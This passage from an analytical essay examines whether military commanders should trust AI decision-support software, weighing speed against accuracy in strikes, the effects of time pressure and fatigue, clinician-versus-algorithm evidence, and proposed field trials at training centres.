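Suppose the staff are right 90% of the time but act in time in only half of cases, while the software is right 75% of the time and acts in time in 90% of cases. The software is better only if a wrong strike does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Above that ratio, the slower staff are the better choice. A commander who worries only about speed could easily miss this, because the opportunities lost to delay may be more obvious at headquarters than the people killed by mistake.

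Competition changed baseball quickly, as described earlier, but clubs could see one another's results every week. An army can rarely tell how much a rival's software has helped. The rival keeps the software's performance secret and may exaggerate it, and even a clear victory could owe more to ammunition, training or luck than to software. Fear of being slower than a rival should push commanders towards adopting AI, but they will have little information about which systems deserve their trust, so they could adopt a bad system as easily as a good one.

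The fear applies most directly to targets that move or shoot back. Choosing a campaign plan a day earlier seldom matters as much as choosing a better one, though that may change if both sides use AI to revise their plans during the fighting. Time pressure may also affect which decisions people favour. In research summarised by Kertzer, including an experiment with time limits, people thinking quickly and intuitively tended to favour retaliation, while those thinking carefully tended to favour diplomacy. An officer in a hurry might therefore accept a recommendation to attack more readily than a recommendation to wait, even if both came from the same software.

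### The case against any transfer

Even if the points above about each condition are right, the studies may not apply to command, because in war the conditions occur together. An officer may be exhausted, in danger, short of time, under orders and deceived all at once, whereas researchers typically change one condition and hold the rest constant. If fatigue alone increases reliance on software and fear of blame alone reduces it, we can't work out their combined effect by adding the two. The combination might even reverse the direction of an effect found in the laboratory. Hay argues that academic studies can't capture these conditions, and that the army can't assume lessons from civilian research will carry over to the battlefield.

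The sceptic can add that Meehl's comparisons depended on a large number of similar cases with outcomes that anyone could count, which a campaign doesn't provide. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether generals resist better algorithms, because no one can show that an algorithm is better.

Clinicians, too, insisted that their cases were unique, but the comparative studies rarely found them more accurate than the rules. Bradford Hill's reply to doctors also applies to generals. If each war is so different that records of earlier wars are useless, so is a general's experience of them. The argument that every war is unique may show that an algorithm is unproven, but it doesn't show that the commander's judgement is better.

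This reply has limits. We know the clinicians were wrong because researchers tested their claim, but hardly anyone has tested the commanders'. One profession can also be right about something that others got wrong, particularly when it faces an opponent who is trying to make its methods fail. Recht describes a spectrum from blackjack, where statistics can guide every bet, to surgery on a condition no doctor has seen before. Identifying a common vehicle is close to blackjack when the enemy isn't hiding it. Planning a new war is closer to the surgery, where both the surgeon and the statistician are handicapped by a lack of data.

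Armies could test part of the sceptic's case. Hay proposes putting AI systems into exercises at combat training centres, with some units rested and others short of sleep, and comparing how soldiers respond to confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. An army that also randomised deadlines and planted decoys could find out whether the effects combine unpredictably. Such trials would provide useful evidence about approving targets, which units can do hundreds of times in an exercise. They would provide much less about campaign plans, because even a large exercise tests only one or two.
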